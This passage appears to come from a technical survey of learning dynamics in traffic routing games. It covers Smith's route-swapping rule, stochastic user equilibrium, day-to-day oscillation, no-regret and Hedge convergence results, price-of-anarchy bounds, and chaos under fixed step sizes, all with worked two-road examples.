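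The rest points of Smith's rule are exactly the equilibria. Drivers never leave a lowest-cost route. If any drivers were on a higher-cost route, some would be switching to a lowest-cost one, and its load would be rising. Loads don't change at a rest point, so every driver must already have the lowest available cost. The same reasoning applies if drivers mostly imitate others but occasionally compare their route with a random alternative, because these comparisons still move traffic away from non-equilibrium points where imitation alone would stop.

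Smith proved that traffic converges to the set of Wardrop equilibria if costs are monotone, meaning that between any two traffic patterns, the changes in load multiplied by the changes in cost never add up to a negative number. Costs can be monotone even when links affect each other unequally and there is no potential. Smith therefore used a different function, which adds up, over every pair of routes, the load on the more expensive route times the squared saving from switching. This function falls as traffic adjusts and is zero only at equilibrium.

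Most proofs of this kind assume that a driver's chance of reconsidering in the next minute does not depend on how long ago they last did so. But a driver halfway through a trip may have to finish it before reconsidering. Kara, Martins and Arcak (2022), in *Population Games With Erlang Clocks*, therefore divide the time between decisions into several stages of random length. With m stages, the standard deviation of the total time is its mean divided by √m, so decisions become more regular as m grows.

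Only drivers who have completed the last stage can switch, so the potential can stop falling for a moment while everyone who would gain by switching is still in an earlier stage. It cannot stay level, because those drivers soon reach the last stage. Kara and colleagues prove that the loads converge to the set of equilibria in every potential game if drivers switch only to better options, as they do under Smith's rule.

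The theorem applies to a differential equation, which only approximates a finite population. Over any fixed period, a large enough population stays close to the equation's path with high probability. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time near equilibrium, but random choices keep moving it around.

### Equilibrium of perceived costs

Real drivers also misjudge travel times. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) asks whether a driver can tell a 16-minute route from one that takes 15 minutes and 59 seconds. *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment* (Daganzo and Sheffi, 1977) extended Wardrop's criterion to allow for such errors. In a stochastic user equilibrium, no driver believes another route would be better, although some may be wrong. The textbook notes that the same mathematics describes drivers who judge time correctly but also care about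 other things, such as scenery.

The usual version assumes that each driver's errors are independent and follow a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. The share of drivers who choose A is then given by the logit formula

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · (cost of B − cost of A)))

where θ measures how strongly drivers react to cost differences, like β in log-linear learning. As *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium* (2026) notes, Fisk showed in 1980 that the logit equilibrium minimises a strictly convex function. This function is the ordinary potential plus 1/θ times a term that rewards spreading traffic over many routes. Strict convexity means that there is only one such equilibrium, even when many combinations of paths would satisfy Wardrop's criterion.

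In the two-road example, the equilibrium share x of drivers on road A solves x = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(2 − 3x))). For θ = 2 this share is 0.599, somewhat below the Wardrop share of 2/3. Road A then costs 0.599 and road B costs 0.801, so a driver on B could save about 0.20 by switching.

### When settling turns into oscillation

To turn this into a day-to-day model, engineers specify how drivers form their perceptions. A standard form appears in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026). After each day, a commuter's perceived cost of a route becomes

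(1 − η) · old perceived cost + η · latest actual cost

and the commuter then chooses by the logit formula. The weight η lies between 0 and 1, and a lower weight means a longer memory. Although η is also called a learning rate, it differs from the step size in Hedge. Here old costs gradually lose their influence, while in Hedge with a fixed step size they all keep counting.

Suppose η = 1/2 and drivers initially see no difference between the roads, so half of them choose A. With θ = 2, the share on A over the first five days is

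0.500, 0.622, 0.595, 0.601, 0.599

and daily play converges to the stochastic user equilibrium. With θ = 8, the first seven days are

0.500, 0.881, 0.172, 0.994, 0.205, 0.992, 0.186

and the share ends up alternating between about 0.19 and 0.99. An equilibrium still exists, at 0.642, but the drivers do not reach it. Their average cost over the cycle is about 1.16, compared with 0.67 at equilibrium.

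A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose drivers overestimate the advantage of A by a small amount. This raises the share on A by θx(1 − x) times the error, and since each extra unit of traffic on A changes the cost difference by 3, the next actual difference is wrong in the opposite direction. After averaging with the old perception, the error is multiplied each day by

1 − η · (1 + 3θx(1 − x))

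with x at its equilibrium value. Small errors die out if this number lies between −1 and 1. For η = 1/2 it is −0.22 at θ = 2 and −2.26 at θ = 8. The table shows how the largest weight that still allows settling depends on θ.

| Reaction strength θ | Equilibrium share on A | Saving still available to drivers on B | Largest weight η that allows settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.29 | any up to 1 |
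| 2 | 0.599 | 0.20 | about 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.13 | about 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.642 | 0.07 | about 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.653 | 0.04 | about 0.17 |

Drivers who react more strongly have an equilibrium closer to Wardrop's, but they need a longer memory to reach it. Under Hedge, which weights old and new costs equally, too large a step size can produce chaos.

In *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network*, Horowitz (1984) examined three models of how drivers on two links make decisions over time. Depending on the model, traffic could converge to equilibrium, oscillate around it, or settle somewhere else, whereas most applied work had assumed that traffic would be at or near equilibrium if one exists and is unique. Horowitz also found conditions that guarantee convergence in two of the three models.

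Horowitz pointed out that even guaranteed convergence can be too slow to be useful. With θ = 4 and η = 1/2, for example, each day's error is 91 per cent as large as the previous day's and in the opposite direction. The error takes about 47 days to shrink a hundredfold, and the roads or the number of travellers may change in that time.

Traffic can settle away from equilibrium if drivers stop learning too soon. If the weight they give the latest day starts at 1/2 and halves every day, about 29 per cent of their initial belief is never erased, because the later weights are too small. When Horowitz found traffic settling away from equilibrium, the level it reached typically depended on the initial loads or perceptions.

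*Stability of the stochastic equilibrium assignment problem* (1999) took up the question for general networks. In 1995 Giulio Cantarella and Ennio Cascetta had already given stability conditions for a broad class of day-to-day models. Their framework includes a second source of inertia, in which only a share r of drivers reconsider each day and the others repeat their choice. The test is to approximate the process near equilibrium by a linear one and check that every eigenvalue of its matrix has absolute value below 1. On the two roads, this works out as

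3θx(1 − x) < (2 − r)(2 − η) / (rη)

At θ = 8 the left side is about 5.5. If everyone reconsiders daily and η = 1/2, the right side is 3, so the equilibrium is unstable. If only half reconsider, the right side rises to 9, and small errors shrink by about half each day on average. This test covers only starts near equilibrium, so it does not exclude a persistent cycle further away.

The overshooting disappears in continuous time. In *A Route-Swapping Dynamical System and Lyapunov Function for Stochastic User Equilibrium*, Smith and Watling adapted Smith's rule to perceived costs, so that its rest points are stochastic user equilibria. For logit choice with monotone costs, a suitable function again decreases along every trajectory. The oscillations in the example therefore come from the daily steps rather than from the errors in perception.

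### Random day-to-day processes

With finitely many drivers, the loads vary randomly from day to day even if perceptions stay fixed. Cascetta (1989), in *A stochastic process approach to the analysis of temporal dynamics*, modelled the sequence of days as a random process and studied its stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of days spent in each state. If drivers remember a fixed number of days, keep the same rule and give every route some chance, this distribution is unique. The probabilities converge to it from any starting point, although daily play keeps changing.

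The average of this distribution does not in general match the stochastic user equilibrium, as Hazelton showed in 2022 for traffic made up of whole vehicles. *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution* (2026) discusses this result. For example, suppose two drivers on the atomic roads each choose independently by the logit formula with θ = 1, using only yesterday's published delays, with a delay of 0 on an empty road. Each driver's chance of choosing A is 0.98 if both took B yesterday, 0.73 if they split, and 0.12 if both took A.

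In the long run, both drivers use A on 46 per cent of days, both use B on 37 per cent, and they split on 18 per cent. On average, 54 per cent of trips use A, whereas the stochastic user equilibrium, calculated from average loads, predicts 60 per cent. The equilibrium also does not show that the drivers usually end up on the same road.

### Limited memory

In most of these models, drivers remember every route, even if they have only a vague idea of its travel cost. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) instead studies travellers who remember only a few routes and forget the one they used least recently. Each day, a navigation service may also show them other routes. They choose among the routes they remember or are shown using the logit formula, and their choice changes which routes they remember next.

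Alqithami defines a "forgetful" Wardrop equilibrium as a state in which the population's memories have a stable distribution given the travel times, and the choices based on those memories produce the same travel times. Alqithami proves that such a state exists under mild conditions.

The simplest case, in which travellers remember only their last route and compare it with one route that the service picks at random, has an exact solution. In the long run, the chance of being on a route is proportional to exp(−θ × cost) times the chance that the service shows it. The flows of travellers between any two routes then balance. The equilibrium is therefore an ordinary logit equilibrium with an extra weight for each route, and it minimises a strictly convex potential. On the two roads, a service that shows A twice as often as B produces the Wardrop share of 2/3 on A for any θ, because the roads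 cost the same at that share and only the weights matter. For longer memories, Alqithami offers only an approximation.

Forgetting can even lower the total cost. On Pigou's roads, if a fraction α of drivers forget the road that everyone uses at equilibrium, the total cost becomes 1 − α + α², which reaches the lowest possible value when half of them forget. Conversely, reminding people of more routes can make traffic worse. Alqithami proves that on every network with at least two paths between one origin and one destination, some cost functions have this effect.

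These results are about equilibria, and Alqithami points out that a unique minimum of the potential does not guarantee that every day-to-day process will reach it. An algorithm that lowers the potential step by step will find the equilibrium, but travellers who all react to yesterday's traffic can overshoot it. Alqithami therefore treats the equilibrium predictions separately from populations that oscillate in the simulations, which do not use data on how real travellers remember routes.

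## Proofs about no-regret learning: average play and daily play

Imitation, Smith's rule and logit choice each describe a specific way of changing routes. Theorems about no-regret learning assume only that each driver's regret per round tends to zero, so that in the long run nobody does noticeably worse than if they had taken the best single route every day. The drivers can use different rules and need not know what rules the others use.

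Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010; first version 2006) proved in *Routing Without Regret* that this assumption is enough to bring traffic in a nonatomic routing game near equilibrium on most days. They measure nearness by the average cost of a trip minus the cost of the cheapest route that day. With 70 per cent of drivers on road A, for example, the average cost is 0.67 and the cheaper road costs 0.60, so the gap is 0.07. The deviation gain is larger, at 0.10, because it counts only what a driver on the worse road could save. Blum and colleagues use the average because a no-regret rule can send a few drivers down bad routes on any given day, for instance to find out what those routes cost.

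### Why large swings cause regret

When the load on a road varies from day to day, its delay varies too, so more drivers use it on its slow days than on its fast ones. If the drivers had instead split in the same average proportions every day, with each day's delays unchanged, their average total delay would have been lower by the covariance between load and delay, summed over all roads. No fixed split can have a lower total delay than the best single route in hindsight, so this sum is at most the average regret.

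On the two roads, this sum is three times the variance of the share on A. When the share alternates between 1/3 and 1, the variance is 1/9, so the regret must be at least 1/3 per day, which is exactly what those drivers have. If regret is 0.03 per day, the share on A has a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

Low regret thus makes most days resemble the average day. If costs are linear, low regret also puts the average day near equilibrium, because a road's cost at its average load equals its average cost. These two costs can differ when cost functions are nonlinear, and the bound that Blum and colleagues prove gets worse as the maximum slope of the cost functions increases.

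They show with an example that the slope of the cost functions has to matter. One road has cost 0 up to a load of 1/3 and cost 1 above that, and the other switches from 0 to 1 at a load of 2/3. At equilibrium, traffic divides exactly 1/3 to 2/3 and every driver's cost is 0. Suppose the first road is slightly overloaded on odd days and the second on even days. The average cost is about 1/3 on odd days and 2/3 on even days, or 1/2 overall. A driver who always took the same road would have a cost of 1 every other day, which also averages 1/2, so there is almost no regret. Yet each day, although the loads are very close to equilibrium, at least a third of the drivers have a cost of 1 while the other road has cost 0.

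The bounds also require very different numbers of rounds. On m parallel links, rules like Hedge reduce regret to ε within a number of rounds proportional to (log m)/ε². With linear costs, the average traffic then has a gap of at most ε. With general costs, Blum and colleagues' proof requires regret of order δ⁴ to guarantee a gap of at most δ on all but a fraction δ of days. Halving δ therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed for the guarantee by 256, although actual play may get there much sooner.

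The regret condition applies to each driver separately, so it rules out the same minority being left on bad routes every day, which a guarantee about most drivers on most days would allow. Blum and colleagues prove that each driver's expected average travel time is close to the travel time of the fastest route on most days.

### From regret to the potential

Krichene and colleagues prove a similar result using the potential. A convex function lies above its tangents, and the slopes of the potential are the route costs. For any day t, this gives

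Φ(day t) − Φ(equilibrium) ≤ drivers' bill on day t − bill for the equilibrium split at day t's delays

For example, if everyone takes road A, the potential is 1/2, which is 1/6 above its minimum, so the left-hand side is 1/6. The delay is then 1 on A and 0 on B, and every driver has a delay of 1. If those delays stayed fixed, the average delay under the equilibrium split would be 2/3. The right-hand side is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is twice as large.

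We then average both sides over all days so far. The equilibrium split is the same every day, so it can't do better on average than the best single route in hindsight. The average of the right-hand side is therefore at most the average regret. If the average regret goes to zero, so does the average amount by which the potential exceeds its minimum.

Krichene and colleagues draw two conclusions from this. First, average play converges to the set of equilibria, because the potential is convex and so its value at the average of the daily states is at most the average of its daily values. This argument works in any game with a convex potential. Second, daily play converges to the set of equilibria, except on a share of days that shrinks to zero. Because the excess is never negative, a small average means that few days have a large excess. For example, if the average excess is 0.001, at most a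 tenth of the days can have an excess above 0.01.

Because these averages use discount weights, "a vanishing share" of rounds may not mean a vanishing fraction of the number of rounds. If round t has weight 1/t, the rounds from n to 2n have about the same total weight, however large n is. The theorem allows play to be far from equilibrium throughout such stretches if they become rare enough for their share of the total weight to vanish, even though at the end of each stretch they make up about half of all rounds so far.

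For Hedge with steps equal to these weights, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, Krichene and colleagues prove that the expected weighted regret is at most

(ρ · ln(1/π) + (ρ/8) · Σ γₜ²) / Σ γₜ

where ρ is an upper bound on costs and π is the smallest starting probability of any route. On the two roads, with an even start and ρ = 2, steps of 1/t give a bound of 0.125 after a million days. Steps of 1/√t give 0.0025. The bound holds for any sequence of costs, including one chosen to mislead the drivers, so the actual regret may be much smaller.

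### Why vanishing regret does not settle daily play

Suppose every driver runs Hedge with suitably shrinking steps, but takes road A on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, regardless of what Hedge chooses. Costs on the two roads never exceed 2, so each exception adds at most 2 to a driver's total cost. The first million days contain 20 exceptions, which add at most 0.00004 to the average daily cost. The modified rule therefore still has vanishing regret, whatever the other drivers do, but daily play never converges because the exceptions never stop.

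The definition of regret allows everyone to make the same exception on the same day, and Blum and colleagues give this as a reason why no theorem about all no-regret rules can cover every day. Drivers with bandit feedback need to make occasional bad choices, and the regret condition doesn't stop them from all doing so at once. To prove that daily play converges, theorists have to assume something about how the rule changes its probabilities.

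### Hedge as an approximation of the replicator equation

Krichene and colleagues do this by comparing Hedge with the replicator equation, whose solutions settle in congestion games. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers are on A, so A costs 0.9 and B costs 0.2. The table shows how the share on A changes in one round of Hedge, using unscaled costs, and how it would change if it moved at the replicator equation's current rate for a time equal to the step size.

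| Step size | Change along the replicator direction | Change under Hedge | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0630 | −0.0828 | 31% |
| 0.1 | −0.00630 | −0.00648 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | −0.000630 | −0.000632 | 0.3% |

Making the step ten times smaller makes the change in each round about ten times smaller and the discrepancy about a hundred times smaller. Reaching the same point on the replicator path takes about ten times as many rounds, so the accumulated discrepancy still falls about tenfold. With steps that shrink to zero, Hedge therefore follows the replicator equation more and more closely over any fixed length of replicator time. Krichene and colleagues call every rule with this property an approximate replicator (AREP) rule.

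This doesn't yet prove convergence, because tiny errors could keep pushing play around forever. The potential rules this out, because the replicator equation lowers it everywhere except at rest points, and once the errors are small enough they cannot keep undoing the decrease. A theorem by Michel Benaïm on such approximations makes this precise, provided that the potential's values at the rest points contain no interval. There are only finitely many such values, because each rest point minimises the potential over the routes in use, and there are finitely many sets of routes. All limit points of daily play are therefore rest points with the same potential.

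On the two roads, the potential at the rest points is 1 if everyone is on B, 1/2 if everyone is on A, and 1/3 at equilibrium. The daily potential must converge to one of these numbers. Hedge also has vanishing regret, so by the earlier theorem, the weighted average of the potential converges to 1/3. A sequence that converges has the same limit as its average, so the daily potential also converges to 1/3, and daily play converges to equilibrium. The same argument works on any network.

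Neither vanishing regret nor following the replicator equation is enough alone. If all drivers take A on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their regret vanishes, but their jumps do not follow the replicator equation. If they instead all start on A and imitate each other, they follow the equation exactly but never try B, so their regret does not vanish.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The step sizes must decrease to zero, but their sum must be infinite. If the steps were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, drivers who started evenly divided would stop learning before the share on A reached 0.57.
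- Players need full feedback, because Hedge updates the probability of every route after each round.
- All drivers in a population must start with the same probabilities, give every route some chance, and use the same rule.
- All populations must use the same sequence of step sizes. Krichene and colleagues leave open whether players with different sequences would also converge.

Krichene and colleagues also require the squares of the step sizes in Hedge to have a finite sum. This allows step sizes of 1/t but rules out 1/√t, even though 1/√t gives the better regret bound. The condition seems stricter than necessary for their proof, since both parts of the argument already hold for step sizes that decrease to zero and have an infinite sum.

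The common start matters because the theorem describes the population's shares, not each driver's probabilities. If half the drivers take A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, half the traffic is on A. After one round of Hedge with a step size of 1, the share on A is 0.546, compared with 0.622 if everyone had started at 0.5, so the population's shares do not follow Hedge. But the model allows different populations to have the same origin and destination. Drivers with finitely many different starting probabilities can therefore be treated as separate populations, and the theorem then applies to them.

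With a fixed step size, even average regret may not vanish. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves that under Hedge on two roads with linear costs, long-run average regret is proportional to the mean squared distance of daily play from equilibrium.

### A simulated network

Krichene and colleagues simulated Hedge on their network with nine links and two populations. Each population started evenly spread over its three paths. The step size in round t was 20/(10 + t), so it fell from 2 to 0.2 over the first ninety rounds. The shares of players on each path oscillated while the steps were large, then converged to equilibrium. In the first population, 81 per cent of players ended up on one path, 19 per cent on another and none on the direct link. The second population split 72, 22 and 5 per cent across its three paths.

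The simulation also tested a simpler rule, which moves the probabilities in a straight line along the replicator direction instead of using exponentials. This rule also converged, even though its theorem requires steps of at most 1/2 and the simulated steps were larger for the first thirty rounds.

### Random costs and a central navigation service

The results so far assume that a given traffic pattern always produces the same delays. On real roads, accidents and weather change these delays from day to day. In *Fast Routing under Uncertainty*, Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021) study learning when costs vary randomly in this way and the target is an equilibrium of the average costs. They measure progress by how far the expected potential is above its minimum.

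With steps of 1/√t, ordinary exponential weights reduces this excess at a rate of about 1/√T after T rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee covers average play, not the traffic on day T. If costs are not random, an accelerated method can achieve 1/T². To reduce the bound a hundredfold, a method with a 1/√T rate needs 10,000 times as many rounds, while one with a 1/T² rate needs ten times as many. But the accelerated method builds up momentum towards the minimum, and with random costs it may not converge. It also needs a step size suited to the steepness of the cost functions.

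Vu and colleagues designed a method, AdaWeight, that achieves both rates without requiring advance knowledge of whether costs are random or how steep they are. In each round it calculates a test flow and a recommended flow and compares their costs. The step size shrinks to zero if large differences keep appearing, but settles at a positive value if the differences fade, as they do when costs are fixed.

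The guarantee covers the recommended flow itself as well as its average over time, because each recommendation is a weighted average of all the trial flows calculated so far, with more weight on recent ones. Drivers follow this average, so a guarantee about average play in effect becomes one about daily play.

Vu and colleagues first tested the methods on a random network with 24 nodes, 276 links and 3,366 paths, adding random noise to the link costs. AdaWeight and ordinary exponential weights converged at about the predicted 1/√T rate, while the accelerated method did not converge. They then used the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, with fixed link costs and 3,000 paths. There, AdaWeight and a well-tuned accelerated method converged much faster than exponential weights. When badly tuned, the accelerated method was slow to start or even diverged.

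In these results, a central service such as a navigation app chooses the whole traffic pattern, and drivers follow its recommendations instead of learning independently. The service must also know the travel times the test flow would have produced under the same conditions, although no traffic follows that flow. The results are therefore closer to fast computation of an equilibrium than to drivers finding one by themselves. *Routing in an Uncertain World* (2022) describes a follow-up method that has the same dependence on T and needs computation and memory per round that grow only linearly with the number of nodes and links.

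### No-regret play with finitely many players

With finitely many players, vanishing regret guarantees only convergence to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is often much larger than the set of Nash equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes, each of which specifies what every player does. No player can lower its expected cost by committing to one option before the outcome is drawn, while the others still follow the draw. A mixed Nash equilibrium also requires the players' choices to be independent.

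If each of the first T rounds has probability 1/T, a player's expected gain from committing to its best fixed option is by definition its regret per round, provided regret counts the player's own effect on the load. As every player's regret per round goes to zero, this distribution of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

The six drivers can have no regret without ever being at equilibrium. Suppose they follow an 18-day timetable. On 12 days, five of them take A and one takes B. On the other 6 days, three take each route. The drivers rotate so that each takes B alone on two days and with two others on three days.

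| Split on A : B | Days | Average cost under the timetable | Average cost of always taking A | Average cost of always taking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 12 | 4.50 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| 3 : 3 | 6 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.00 |
| All days | 18 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.78 |

Each driver does better under the timetable than by always taking A or always taking B, so regret is negative. But every day some driver could gain by switching. When the split is 5:1, a driver on A would save 1 by moving to B, and when it is 3:3, a driver on B would save 2 by moving to A. The average delay is also 4.5, compared with 4 at a pure equilibrium.

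This timetable also meets a stronger condition, that players have no swap regret. A player has swap regret if it could have lowered its cost by replacing one option with another every time it used it, for example by taking B on every day when it took A. On the days when a driver takes A, the average cost is 4.54, and it would be 4.92 on B. On the days when a driver takes B, the average cost is 4.40, and it would be 4.80 on A. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) notes that play without swap regret converges to correlated equilibria, in which players have no reason to switch even after learning which option the draw assigns to them.

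A no-regret rule can include a fixed sequence of moves. In the lecture slides *Learning and Games, day 4*, Tardos describes how to turn any coarse correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities into a repeating sequence. Players can follow the sequence as long as everyone else does, and switch permanently to a rule such as Hedge if anyone departs from it. Under this rule, their regret vanishes against any opponents. Therefore, no theorem about all no-regret rules can guarantee that play in atomic games is a Nash equilibrium, even on most days.

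### Multiplicative weights with finitely many players

*Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) proves a stronger result for one kind of rule. In almost all atomic congestion games, players who use multiplicative weights converge to pure equilibria. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) explains that the replicator equation approximates the players' random process when the steps are small enough. Each player has its own probabilities in this version of the equation, whereas a whole population shares them in the nonatomic version.

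In general, the limit is a weakly stable equilibrium. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) defines an equilibrium as weakly stable if, for any two players who randomise, fixing one on any of its options leaves the other indifferent between the options it uses. Pure equilibria meet this condition automatically because nobody randomises.

The six drivers' mixed equilibrium is not weakly stable. If one driver always takes A instead of taking it with probability 11/15, the others face an expected delay of 4.93 on A and 4.13 on B, so they are no longer indifferent between the two. The only weakly stable equilibria in this game are the fifteen pure ones.

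Play moves away from the mixed equilibrium because that equilibrium is a saddle point of the expected potential, not a minimum. If one driver raises their probability of taking A by a small amount δ and another lowers theirs by δ, the expected potential falls by 3δ². The driver who uses A more makes A less attractive to the other, who then uses it less, which makes A more attractive to the first. Under the replicator equation, a small difference between two drivers' probabilities doubles about every 1.2 units of time. Eventually the drivers specialise, with four on A and two on B.

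If all six drivers start with the same probability and follow the replicator equation exactly, they stay identical and converge to the mixed equilibrium. Identical starting points have the opposite effect in a large population. Among the six drivers, even the slightest difference grows and leads them away from the mixed equilibrium. In actual play, the drivers' random choices can create such differences.

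Games with ties are among the exceptions where the limit may be mixed. In the two-driver game, if one driver always takes A, the other has a cost of 2 on either road and can randomise between them with any probabilities. This equilibrium is mixed but weakly stable, because only one player randomises.

The continuous-time argument does not fully cover actual play, because players adjust in discrete rounds. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) notes that no general result connects the behaviour of such a differential equation with that of the discrete rule behind it. Step size matters in atomic games too. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found limit cycles and chaos with fixed steps.

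### Bounds on cost without convergence

Even when no-regret play does not converge, its long-run average total cost in many congestion games is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible total cost. Blum, Hajiaghayi, Ligett and Roth introduced the term "price of total anarchy" in 2008 for the largest possible ratio between the two.

Suppose k of the six drivers are on A one day. The costs they would each have had on A, if the other five had kept their choices, add up to 5k + 6. The corresponding sum for B is 72 − 10k. If no driver has regret, their average total cost is at most the average of 5k + 6 and at most the average of 72 − 10k. It is therefore at most two thirds of the first average plus one third of the second, which is 28 whatever the values of k. The mixed equilibrium has an expected total cost of exactly 28, and the lowest possible total is 24, so the price of total anarchy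 is exactly 7/6.

In 2009 Tim Roughgarden described a general method for proving such bounds. Let s be the players' actual choices, s* any other set of choices, such as the best one, and C the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s and s*,

Σᵢ (cost to player i of switching alone from s to its choice in s*) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s)

with μ below 1. If s is a pure equilibrium, nobody gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side. It follows that C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), and so C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s*).

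The same argument works for no-regret play. The choice that s* assigns to a player is a fixed option, so over many rounds the player does at least as well as if it had always chosen that option, apart from the player's regret. Averaging the inequality over all rounds gives the same ratio, λ/(1 − μ), plus a term that vanishes as average regret does. The argument doesn't require play to converge or the players to use the same rule.

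For atomic games with linear costs, the numbers are λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. To see why, suppose z players use a resource in s and y players use it in s*. A player who switches to it alone finds at most z + 1 users there, including itself. If the resource's cost equals its load, the y players would together pay at most y(z + 1). For all non-negative whole numbers,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

and y² and z² are the total costs on this resource in s* and s. Adding up over all resources shows that the game is smooth, and the ratio is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. This equals the worst price of anarchy for pure equilibria in such games, so players who never settle have the same worst-case guarantee as players who reach equilibrium. For a particular game the guarantee can be loose. It limits the six drivers to a total of 60, although their true maximum is 28.

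For nonatomic games with linear costs, the ratio is 4/3, again the same as at equilibrium. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses's short proof for equilibria needs only a small change. Its first step is that the drivers' total delay is no more than the best arrangement's would be if each road's delay stayed the same. This now holds on average over the days, up to a term for the drivers' regret. The other steps apply to each day separately. The drivers' average daily total delay is therefore at most 4/3 of the optimum, plus a term that vanishes as their regret does. Blum and colleagues prove a more general version, which extends Roughgarden and Tardos's price-of-anarchy bounds for other cost functions to no-regret drivers. Pigou's roads show that 4/3 can't be improved, since drivers who all take the variable road every day have no regret.

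Blum and colleagues also prove a bound for individual players in one atomic game. Players of different weights, adding up to 1, choose among m identical roads whose cost equals their load. If a player of weight w uses a rule like Hedge, the average load from other players on the roads it chooses is at most (1 − w)/m, apart from a small error. This bound holds even if the loads never settle, and it equals the load the player would expect from the others if everyone chose a road uniformly at random, which is an equilibrium of the game.

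All these bounds concern the sum or average of the players' costs, and they can fail when the aim is to limit the highest load. In the load-balancing game that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced, players assign jobs to machines, and the social cost is the expected load of the busiest machine. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this game has correlated equilibria exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. No-regret players could in principle follow such an equilibrium indefinitely, but the convergence result for multiplicative weights shows that a common learning rule can avoid it.

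## Proofs that fixed step sizes can produce cycles and chaos

The proof that daily play converges under Hedge requires step sizes that shrink to zero, so drivers react less and less to each new delay. With a fixed step size, drivers keep reacting and may keep overshooting. Most proofs about fixed step sizes concern two roads, where a single number describes the traffic.

### A linear rule and an exponential one

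Hedge multiplies the probability of an option with cost c by exp(−ηc) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Palaiopanos and colleagues write this factor as (1 − ε)^c and compare it with the linear factor 1 − εc. For small ε the two factors are almost equal, and both rules approach the replicator equation as ε shrinks.

They prove that the linear rule converges in every atomic congestion game whose rest points are isolated. If every option starts with positive probability, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. All players update at once, and each can use a different ε, which can stay fixed. Players respond to expected costs, so the process is deterministic.

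The proof shows that the expected potential falls in every round until play comes to rest. It uses an inequality that Baum and Eagon proved for polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. If we multiply each probability by the polynomial's slope in that direction and rescale, the polynomial's value rises unless the probabilities stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues apply this to a constant minus the expected potential. The slope for each option is then 1/ε minus the option's cost, and the procedure is the linear rule.

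The argument works only if ε is "admissible", meaning that 1 − εc is positive for every possible cost c. The six drivers in the earlier example each have a cost of 12 if they all take road B, so ε must be below 1/12. With 600 drivers on the same roads, it must be below 1/1,200. Under the theorem, players can therefore keep the same step size over time, but the upper limit on that step size falls as demand grows.

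The exponential rule has no such limit, and it can fail to converge in very small games. One example has two players and two identical roads, where each player's cost is half the number of players on their road. With ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, almost every start at which both players have the same probabilities leads to a two-round cycle, in which each player's probability of taking the first road alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855. When one road costs 40 per cent more than the other and ε = 1 − e⁻⁴⁰, there are cycles of every length, and from some starts play never settles into a cycle.

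The linear rule converges at these values of ε, but the comparison is not quite even, because the same ε changes weights much more under the exponential rule. At ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, a cost of 1/2 divides an option's weight by about 2 under the linear rule and by about 150 under the exponential rule.

The identical starts matter too. If the two players start at 0.60 and 0.59 in the first game, the difference grows, and after five rounds they have almost reached a pure equilibrium, in which one takes the first road with probability 0.996 and the other with probability 0.004. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018) extended the chaos result to all two-player games on two roads with linear costs and an uneven mixed equilibrium, again for identical starts.

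### The instability threshold

With a continuum of drivers, no single driver can break the symmetry this way. *The route to chaos in routing games* studies a total demand N that splits between road A, with cost αNx, and road B, with cost βN(1 − x), where x is the share of demand on A. All drivers use Hedge with the same step size η and the same starting probabilities.

Each day Hedge multiplies the odds of taking A, x/(1 − x), by exp(−η · (cost of A − cost of B)). The cost difference is αNx − βN(1 − x), which equals (α + β)N(x − b), where b = β/(α + β) is the equilibrium share. Converting the odds back into a share gives the next day's traffic:

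x → x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))), with a = (α + β)Nη

The number a equals the step size times the amount by which the cost difference changes when all the traffic moves from B to A, so it also depends on demand.

Close to equilibrium, each day multiplies the error x − b by about 1 − ab(1 − b). Small errors die out if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so they grow and traffic moves away from equilibrium once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). This threshold is lowest, at 8, when the roads are identical.

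On the two roads used throughout, each driver adds one unit of delay to A or two to B, so α + β = 3 and b = 2/3. The threshold is then a = 9. With a step size of 0.01, a is 0.03 times the number of drivers, so traffic stops settling when there are more than 300 drivers.

Two identical roads (b = 1/2) show the difference most simply. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers start on A. With a = 4, the shares on the first three days are

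0.600, 0.501, 0.500

and traffic has practically reached equilibrium. With a = 12, they are

0.600, 0.311, 0.813, 0.092, 0.931, 0.071, 0.929, 0.071

and traffic goes on alternating between about 0.07 and 0.93. On identical roads, every start with both roads in use leads to equilibrium if a is at most 8. Above 8, all but countably many starts lead to a two-day cycle.

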